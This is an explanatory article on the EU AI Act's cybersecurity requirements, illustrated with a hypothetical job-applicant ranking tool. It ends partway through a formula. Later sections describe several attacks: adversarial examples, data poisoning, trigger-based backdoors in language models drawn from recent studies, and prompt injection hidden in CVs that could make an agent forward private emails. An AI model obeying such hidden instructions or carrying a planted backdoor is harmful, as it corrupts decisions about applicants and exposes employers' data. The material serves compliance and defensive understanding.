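# Cybersecurity of AI systems under the EU AI Act: complexity, changing threats and third-party components

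## What is an AI system made of, and which EU rules cover its security?

The cybersecurity of an AI system is its protection against people who try to change what it does, take information out of it or stop it from working. The main EU law on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act places the duty to secure a system mostly on the provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name. Even careful providers find this duty hard to meet. An AI system can go wrong through its training data and the text it processes, as well as through ordinary bugs. Attack methods also change quickly, and providers usually make only a small part of what they sell.

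### Training, weights and inference

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by trial and correction. For a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, training works as follows.

The developer gathers a great mass of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability for the token that really came next and turns it into an error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 an error of about 4.6. For each weight the program then computes the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error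 would grow if that weight grew, and takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The program repeats this across trillions of tokens, and the developer keeps the final weights. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and briefly continues the same procedure on a smaller, specialised data set. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, similarly defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters".

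Inference is the use of the trained model. The weights stay fixed while the model computes an output from an input, one token at a time if it is a language model. An engineer who wants to know why two similar CVs received different scores can't look up the line of code responsible, because any rule the model follows is spread across billions of weights.

The Act covers more than trained models. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, AI systems also include programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules written by human experts. Such a program may have no weights. Most attacks specific to AI, however, target trained models.

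### The parts of a system

The European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. In practice, these also include databases, filters that check inputs and outputs, software libraries (ready-made code that programmers reuse) and cloud services (rented computers and storage).

A hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants shows how AI systems are commonly built. A small software company sells the tool to employers. A recruiter uploads a vacancy and a set of CVs. The tool converts each CV into plain text, combines it with the vacancy and a set of instructions, and sends everything to a language model that another company hosts on its own servers. The request passes through a gateway library, an open-source package that lets programmers call many companies' models in the same way and handles the secret access keys for each. The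 model returns a score with a few lines of reasons. A filter checks for remarks about age or religion, a database stores the result, and the recruiter sees a ranked list.

The software company bought 20,000 old job applications, each with a recruiter's verdict attached, and paid the model company to fine-tune a copy of the language model on them.

| Part | What it does | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
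| Instructions, scoring code, web pages | Prepares requests and shows the ranking | The software company |
| Language model | Computes scores and reasons | The model company |
| Fine-tuning data | Supplies examples of recruiters' verdicts | Employers and their recruiters, through a data broker |
| Fine-tuned weights | Adapts the model to recruitment | The model company's training service, from the broker's data |
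| Gateway library | Passes requests to the model and handles keys | Open-source maintainers |
| Document converter and other libraries | Turns CV files into text, among other chores | Volunteers and other companies |
| Output filter | Blocks unsuitable remarks | A specialist supplier |
| Database and servers | Stores CVs and runs the tool's own code | A cloud company |

Only the first row is wholly the software company's own work.

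Security specialists usually aim to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can get it. Here, that information includes the CVs, the access keys and the fine-tuned weights, which cost money to make. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without authority, so the ranking is the one the system was designed to produce. Availability means that the tool works when the recruiter needs it. A single fault can compromise all three. For example, a thief who obtains the cloud company's database password could copy the CVs, change a stored score or delete all the data.

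In this setting, a loss of data integrity can also affect how the tool behaves. Someone who inserts altered applications into the broker's files may change how the tool ranks people without modifying its code.

### Who counts as what under the Act

In the definition the European Commission reproduces, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The software company is therefore the provider of the ranking tool. The employer is the deployer, the party that uses a system under its authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. The broker and the library's maintainers supply components and are neither providers nor deployers of this tool.

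The model company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into many systems. Because "wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission gave a rule of thumb in an earlier edition of its answers. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

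Fine-tuning almost certainly does not make the software company a provider of the model as well. Under the Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original computation, and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and the 20,000 applications come to 20 million tokens. At the customary estimate of six operations per weight per token, one pass over the data takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which is less than 1/250,000 of that threshold.

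The ranking tool is a high-risk system because of its use. The Act puts two kinds of system in that class. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, where that law requires an outside assessment. The second is stand-alone AI with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. One of these is employment, where the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A provider can avoid the classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling.

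When the Commission prepared its proposal for the AI Act, it was estimated that 85% of AI systems would face none of the Act's requirements, including those on security.

The word "agent" has no legal definition. The European Commission describes an agent as something that takes in input from its environment and carries out actions based on it, for example by calling other software. The ranking tool is not an agent if it only gives a recruiter a list, but it becomes one if the provider lets it search the employer's mailbox for references and send interview invitations. The ordinary rules for systems and models apply to agents, which are not a separate category.

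### How EU product law works

The Act follows the model of EU product law, which also governs toys and lifts. Legislators set essential requirements, which define the result in general terms and leave the technical means open. European standardisation organisations then write harmonised standards that turn these requirements into technical detail. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show in another way that it meets the requirements. Before release, a conformity assessment shows whether the system meets the requirements. The provider carries it out alone or, in some cases, with an independent examiner called a notified body. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most stand-alone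 high-risk systems, makes an entry in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities monitor systems after release.

### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

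The European Union explained the delay in the preamble. Standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were all late. Companies faced a heavier burden than the legislators had expected, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs. It also said there that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. This is mostly fair as a statement about the requirements themselves, but Article 15 will not yet protect an applicant whom the tool ranks in early 2027.

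The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so Article 15 will apply even if the standards are late again. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the rules should start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with final deadlines in case they were not. Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates 16 and 12 months after the original ones, the same as the Commission's proposed final deadlines.

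Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. So in December 2026 the model company in the example has legal duties as a provider, unless its model was on the market before August 2025, in which case it has until August 2027 to comply. The software company's high-risk duties don't start for another year.

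Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave the old cut-off of August 2026 after the law had changed, but the regulation prevails. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, provided its design does not change significantly. That condition may be hard to meet if the tool's central component is another company's model, because that company can retire the model and the provider would then have to replace it.

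### What the Omnibus changed in the security provisions

The EU has not changed the text of Article 15, but it has changed related provisions. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system is treated as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, and meets the conditions set there. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus repeats it to make it easier to find. A new Article 2(13), which covers only AI systems embedded in products, allows the Commission to limit the application of several requirements, including Article 15, where sectoral law protects people at least as well.

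Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, changed more. The Omnibus rewrote the passages on an earlier provider's duties to a later one and on the written agreement between a provider and its suppliers. The article now names AI models among the supplied items that need such an agreement, and breaches can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components, such as the gateway library, remain exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

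The Omnibus replaced the third paragraph of Article 43, on conformity assessment, but that paragraph concerns AI systems embedded in products, so the change does not affect the ranking tool. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. A new Article 75(1a) redirects some of those reports to the AI Office, which supervises AI for the Commission, mainly where one company or group has developed both the model and the system built on it. The ranking tool runs on someone else's model, so its provider would normally report to the national authority.

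## How secure does the AI Act require an AI system to be?

The AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be secure enough for its purpose and its risks. It sets no minimum score, and a provider doesn't break the law merely because an attack succeeds. The central rule is in Article 15(1) and (5), and Articles 8 and 9 govern how a provider works out what level of security is enough.

### The general duty

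*Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires in paragraph 1 that high-risk systems be designed and developed to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness is roughly the ability to keep working properly despite errors and faults. The systems must also perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle.

The duty begins with design, because some of the decisions that matter most for security come early. The software company in the running example has to decide whether the language model in its ranking tool reads the whole text of a CV or only a few selected fields. It therefore can't finish the tool first and buy security for it afterwards.

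The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" cybersecurity, and it does less to develop a measure for cybersecurity than for accuracy and robustness. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 13 partly closes the gap by requiring the instructions to also state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested for and that the deployer can expect. An employer is therefore entitled to this information, but two providers may express it in ways that cannot be compared.

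"Consistently" and "lifecycle" are harder to interpret. The Act defines neither, and Articles 12 and 72 instead use "lifetime", which may mean only the period of use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines both words in its legal and technical analysis of these provisions.

Consistent accuracy has a fairly natural meaning, which is that the tool should rank as well in June as it did in January. Security is different because a system can become less secure without changing. If someone publishes a new way of hiding instructions in a PDF, the tool becomes easier to attack even though its weights and code are the same. The better reading is that the level of security must stay appropriate, so the provider has to keep working on the tool rather than leave it unchanged. Article 9 supports this because it treats risk management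 as a continuous process over the system's entire lifecycle.

### The duty to resist attacks

Paragraph 5 more specifically requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting system vulnerabilities.

"Resilient" is a weaker requirement than "immune". The same paragraph also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The legislators evidently expected some attacks to succeed, since they required more than prevention.

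"Unauthorised third parties" plainly covers a stranger who breaks into the database. It probably also covers an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, because the employer asked for information about the applicant, not instructions to the ranking model. It is less clear whether the term covers a recruiter who uses a valid account to manipulate the tool and help a friend. Recital 76, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains the cybersecurity requirement, refers to "malicious third parties", which doesn't resolve the question. Even if paragraph 5 doesn't cover the recruiter, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

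Paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks, which suggests that it covers theft. The words "alter their use, outputs or performance" would not cover theft on their own, because copying the CVs or the fine-tuned weights doesn't change how the tool ranks people. Recital 76 is wider and includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". One of its examples is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

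"System vulnerabilities" include weaknesses outside the model. According to recital 76, attackers can exploit the training data, the trained model, the system's other digital assets or the underlying computing infrastructure. A flaw in the gateway library therefore counts, even though the library is ordinary third-party software.

Paragraph 5 then names five matters that the technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must address "where appropriate".

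| Matter | Meaning in Article 15(5) | Example in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data set | Someone slips altered applications into the broker's files |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Someone tampers with the language model before the fine-tuning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs that an attacker designs to make the model err | An applicant phrases a weak CV so that it scores highly |
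| Confidentiality attacks | No definition | Someone questions the model until it repeats passages from old applications |
| Model flaws | No definition | Uncertain |

The list grew during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. It mentioned measures to prevent and control for attacks, but not to detect, respond to or resolve them.

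The phrase "where appropriate" means that providers do not have to take measures that would serve no purpose. For example, a program that runs on rules written by human experts has no training data to poison, so its provider needs no measures against data poisoning.

Paragraph 5 does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. It probably falls under inputs that make the model err, if obeying the wrong person is an error. Even if it is not an error, because developers trained the model to follow instructions in its input, a provider has little basis for excluding prompt injection. The technical solutions must "include" measures against the listed matters, so the list is open. The first sentence of paragraph 5 also covers attempts to alter a system's output, such as a hidden instruction that changes a ranking.

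### What counts as appropriate

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, providers must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, taking into account the system's intended purpose, "the generally acknowledged state of the art" and the risk management system that Article 9 prescribes.

The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. Suppose one version of the ranking tool orders 30 applications for a recruiter who reads them all, and another removes 9,000 of 10,000 applications before anyone reads them. Even if the code is the same, a manipulated score does far more damage in the second case, so a level of protection that is appropriate for the first may be too low for the second.

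The state of the art does not require a provider to adopt a defence that exists only in very recent research, because specialists have not generally acknowledged it yet. It also does not allow a provider to rely on a method that specialists have given up. The Act doesn't specify whose acknowledgement counts. A harmonised standard would be the obvious reference, but the draft on cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282*, reached the public enquiry stage only in May 2026. *The risk of unreliable standards*, an article on cybersecurity in the Act, criticises this dependence on standardisation. It also finds little sign that the legislators used the work of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on the risks to AI.

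The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider estimates these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, takes account of what it learns once the system is on the market, and adopts measures against the risks it has identified. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 9 does not cover commercial loss, such as the investment lost if a competitor steals the fine-tuned weights. It does cover the risk that someone might extract the applicants' personal details from those weights.

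Article 9 also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. To guard against hidden instructions in CVs, the software company could design its converter to discard any text that a person looking at the page would not see. As a control, it could flag CVs whose score drops sharply when the model receives only the job titles and dates. It could also warn recruiters that a high score may come from manipulation.

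The residual risk, meaning whatever risk is left, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, but Article 9 does not specify who decides what is acceptable or by what standard. In practice the provider decides first, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes connecting acceptable residual risk and the state of the art with proportionality and with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle from British safety law. Under that principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

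This is a sensible reading, but Article 9 is not identical to ALARP. A measure can be "technically feasible" and still ruinously expensive, so any limit based on cost has to come from other wording in the Article. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Article 9(4) requires an appropriate balance when the provider implements the various requirements together.

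The balance matters because security measures can harm other things the Act protects, such as accuracy and fairness. For example, a filter that rejects every CV containing text that resembles an instruction to a language model would catch many attacks, but it would also reject an honest security engineer who lists prompt injection as a speciality and quotes an example.

Providers must also test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. Suppose the software company decides that a hidden instruction may change the shortlist in at most 1% of attempts. It runs 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts would be

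0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%, so the result is fairly good evidence that the rate is below the threshold. It is evidence only about attacks like the ones in the test, however. A real attacker can look for a different one.

Article 9 allows some risk to remain and regulates how much, so providers cannot be under a duty to stop every attack. A provider that assessed the risk properly, used acknowledged defences and left an acceptable remainder may have complied even if an attack later succeeds. A provider can also be in breach before anyone attacks its system, for instance because it never considered that applicants might manipulate their CVs.

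A small provider's AI system has to be as secure as a multinational's system with the same purpose and risks. Article 17(2) has always made the effort put into a provider's quality management system proportionate to the organisation's size, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) only added a specific mention of smaller companies. The software company may therefore manage with shorter procedures and fewer committees than a multinational, but Article 17(2) also requires every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance.

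### Attacks, accidents and organisational measures

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem. Robustness, in Article 15(4), concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its surroundings, while cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), concerns deliberate attacks on the system. If the converter scrambles a two-column CV and the model misreads it, that is a robustness problem. If an applicant uses two columns because they have learned that scrambled columns raise the score, the same technical failure is a cybersecurity problem.

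They point out that this division does not match the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That law defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats, and a cyber threat can be any "circumstance, event or action" that might harm a network or information system, including a fire in a data centre. ENISA's catalogue of risks to AI, as *The risk of unreliable standards* reproduces it, also includes unintentional damage, outages and disasters alongside deliberate abuse. "Cybersecurity" therefore has a narrower meaning in Article 15(5) than elsewhere in EU law.

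The practical harm is probably limited, because the AI Act deals with accidents one paragraph earlier, where it suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The mismatch could still cause trouble with certification. Under Article 42, a system certified through a scheme set up under the Cybersecurity Act can be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A provider might wrongly assume that a certificate covering outages also shows that the system meets the robustness requirements.

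The duties also differ in strength. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues note that the stronger phrase applies only to robustness. However, paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of both robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 9 requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible, whether they come from attacks or accidents. It is therefore unconvincing to infer that attacks deserve less effort than accidents. It is also unconvincing to read the unqualified "resilient" as an absolute requirement, with which no provider using a language model could comply.

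A more serious criticism is that Article 15(5) refers only to technical solutions for cybersecurity, whereas Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures" for robustness. Organisational measures include deciding who may change the training data, cancelling the passwords of employees who leave, and practising what to do after a break-in. Many attacks succeed because someone neglected such measures, yet a literal reader could conclude that the Act does not require them for cybersecurity.

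Other provisions make that conclusion hard to maintain. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient, without restricting how the provider achieves this. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system with written procedures for testing, data management and risk management, and clear staff responsibilities. Jugel, in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation from the Commission's AI Office, likewise places cybersecurity within risk and quality management, and says that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act.

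Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures, but only to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. If the provider's instructions don't mention shared passwords, Article 26 adds little about them. So the omission in Article 15(5) looks more like poor drafting than a real exemption for providers, but deployers' duties under Article 26 depend largely on the provider's instructions.

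### Which weaknesses are specific to AI?

The list in Article 15(5) applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI component was replaced with something other than AI, and as ordinary otherwise.

An applicant might write, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to give this candidate the top score. If a simple program that counts keywords from the vacancy replaced the language model, the instruction would have no effect because the program can't follow instructions, so by this test the weakness is AI-specific.

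A bug in the gateway library that exposes the secret access keys is an ordinary weakness. If a conventional scoring service on another company's servers replaced the language model, the tool would still need keys to reach it, and the bug would still expose them.

Both answers are reasonable, but each depends on a choice that the test leaves open. For the hidden text, the answer depends on how one defines the weakness. Replacing the model with the keyword counter removes the weakness if it is defined as the system following instructions in hidden text, but not if it is defined as hidden text changing the ranking, because an applicant can also cheat the counter by pasting the whole vacancy into the CV in white letters. For the library, the answer depends on how much one replaces. Programmers install a gateway library to call language models, so moving the scoring to a program on the software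 company's own computer would remove the library and its bug. But it would be odd to call leaked keys an AI-specific vulnerability for that reason.

The legal definition of AI adds to the difficulty because some rule-based programs count as AI under the Act, so a provider may not be sure that the imagined substitute is free of AI. Attacks that combine AI-specific and ordinary elements are also hard to classify. If an attacker copies fine-tuned weights from a badly configured server, the stolen weights exist only because the system uses AI, but the same misconfiguration could expose a customer list.

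The classification often makes little difference, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers both kinds of weakness. It matters most when a provider has to show that it considered the listed attacks. A provider that uses the Cyber Resilience Act still has to consider these attacks, because according to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment under that law should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

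"Model flaws" is the vaguest item on the list. Nolte and colleagues find that the phrase has no settled technical meaning. It is also out of place, since the other items are attacks or the means of attack and a flaw is neither. If the phrase meant any defect in a model, it would include problems that the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness already cover. It fits the paragraph better if read more narrowly, as a weakness in the model that an outsider could exploit. Suppose the ranking model gives extra points for the word "spearheaded". While nobody knows this, it only makes the tool somewhat inaccurate, but it becomes a vulnerability once a website advises applicants to use the word five times.

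### When the state of the art falls short

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, examined the requirement before the Act was final. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) contains its four guiding principles for compliance:

1. The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components, such as the model.
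2. Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account.
3. Security needs an integrated and continuous approach, with proven cybersecurity practices as well as controls specific to AI.
4. The state of the art for securing AI models has limits.

Together, these principles allow a provider to use a model that it cannot fully secure, provided that other parts of the system contain the risk effectively. The software company may never be able to guarantee that its language model ignores instructions in a CV. But it can strip out invisible text, limit the model's access to one CV and one vacancy at a time, and show the recruiter the original document beside the score. An attacker who gets past the converter then obtains one inflated score, which a recruiter may notice.

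The same model is much harder to contain if the provider turns the tool into an agent that reads the employer's mailbox and sends invitations. An instruction hidden in a CV could then cause the agent to forward private emails. The provider might require a person to approve every message, or it might have to drop the feature.

The Joint Research Centre warned in its report for the European Commission that, even with containment, some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may not be able to comply with the cybersecurity requirement. This puts two parts of the legal standard in conflict. A provider that has applied every acknowledged defence has done enough if the state of the art limits what the law can demand, but may still have a system it cannot lawfully sell if acceptable residual risk is a separate condition.

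The warning assumes the stricter view and concerned the draft Act, which required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". The final Act requires this "as far as technically feasible". A provider could also argue from Article 9(3) that Article 9 does not cover risks that nobody can reasonably mitigate. This argument is limited, because leaving out a dangerous function is also a design decision. The provider of the agent can nearly always eliminate the risk to the mailbox by not connecting the mailbox. Article 9(5) also makes no exception for unacceptable risks that are beyond the state of the art, so the text better supports the stricter view. The courts will have little occasion to decide the point before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

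## How can an AI system be attacked in ways ordinary software cannot?

Attackers usually break into ordinary software by exploiting a mistake in the code, which a programmer can correct once it is found. Many attacks on a trained model need no such mistake. Training makes a model reproduce regularities in its data, so an attacker who can alter the data can change how the model behaves. A language model can also act on instructions in any text it processes, including text written by an attacker.

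In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify these attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The goal may be to damage integrity, availability or confidentiality (usually called privacy in this field). With generative AI, it may also be misuse, which means getting a system to produce something its owner has tried to prevent. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs.

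The classification separates predictive AI, which scores or sorts things, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The ranking tool belongs to both categories because it uses a generative model to produce a score.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example may differ from an ordinary input only by changes too small for a person to notice. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds that learn weights, shows why such changes can be enough to make a model err. It computes

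score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are features (numbers that describe the input), the w's are weights and b is a constant. Suppose the model accepts an input if the score is above zero, and an attacker who wants a rejection may change each feature by at most ε. If the attacker adds d₁ to the first feature, d₂ to the second and so on, the score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. Each term can be as low as −ε|wᵢ|. To reach that value, the attacker moves the feature by the full ε, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if it is negative. Doing this for every feature lowers the score by

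ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no permitted change can lower it further.

A model might have 1,000 features on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights that are all 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes every feature by ε = 0.05, each change moves the score by only 0.005, but together they can move it by 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5. A score of 3 can then become −2, and the model rejects an input it had comfortably accepted. With 100 features, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.5. Images are easy targets partly because they have so many pixels.

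Random noise of the same size has little effect. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.05 × √(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.16. A provider who tested this model with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

Neural networks behave almost linearly over small enough changes to the input, so the attacker can replace each weight in the linear calculation with the slope of the score with respect to that feature. The attack uses these slopes to adjust the input while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses slopes to adjust the weights.

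Computing the slopes exactly requires white-box access. A black-box attacker can estimate them by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and use the same inputs against the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

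The changes can also be physical. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Text is harder to alter because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. An applicant has to replace whole words while keeping the CV plausible, for instance by trying different descriptions of the same job until the score rises.

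Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating an optimal change. Because the sample included only pages marked as uncertain, it can't show how many other adversarial examples got past the detector without being marked.

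### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning changes the model itself by tampering with the data it learns from. The crudest method is to falsify labels. Someone with access to the data broker's files could reverse the recruiters' verdicts on thousands of old applications, and the fine-tuned model would rank all applicants less accurately. The software company would probably notice, because ordinary accuracy tests would show the decline. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the output for only a few chosen inputs.

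Some attackers control the training examples but not their labels. Former applicants, for example, wrote the applications in the broker's files, but recruiters labelled them. Researchers call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning, and it generally takes more poisoned examples than one where the attacker also controls the labels.

Most documented poisoning cases involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. The ranking tool's weights change only during fine-tuning, so an attacker has to tamper with the data before then.

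A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so the model can pass every test.

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began like normal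 text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average error per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 indicated a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

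The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo what the model has learned about it. Clean text may still have some effect, since in a separate experiment, further training on it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

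The main backdoor only made a model produce nonsense after the trigger. This could put a service out of action for certain inputs, but the backdoor did not make the model leak information or carry out an attacker's instructions. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Models with 13 billion weights are also small by current standards, so applying the result to the leading models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

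Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the ranking tool's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, much as the software company uses the model company's service. None of these results show how many altered applications it would take to plant a trigger that raises an applicant's score, and the figure of 250 was measured for a different behaviour at a different stage of training.

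Adding clean data to poisoned training data can even make a backdoor work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German. They then had it continue sequences of numbers for a user named Michael, and kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

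Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Lists of numbers can pass on a preference for German through what earlier researchers called subliminal learning, which they found happens only between models that start from the same weights. But dilution also strengthened the poison in a small image classifier, where no subliminal learning was involved. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it misread 60.5%.

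Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data remove an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the training procedure can link German to either one. It mostly links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name and without any influence of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified model of this process gives the fraction L of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger:

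L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

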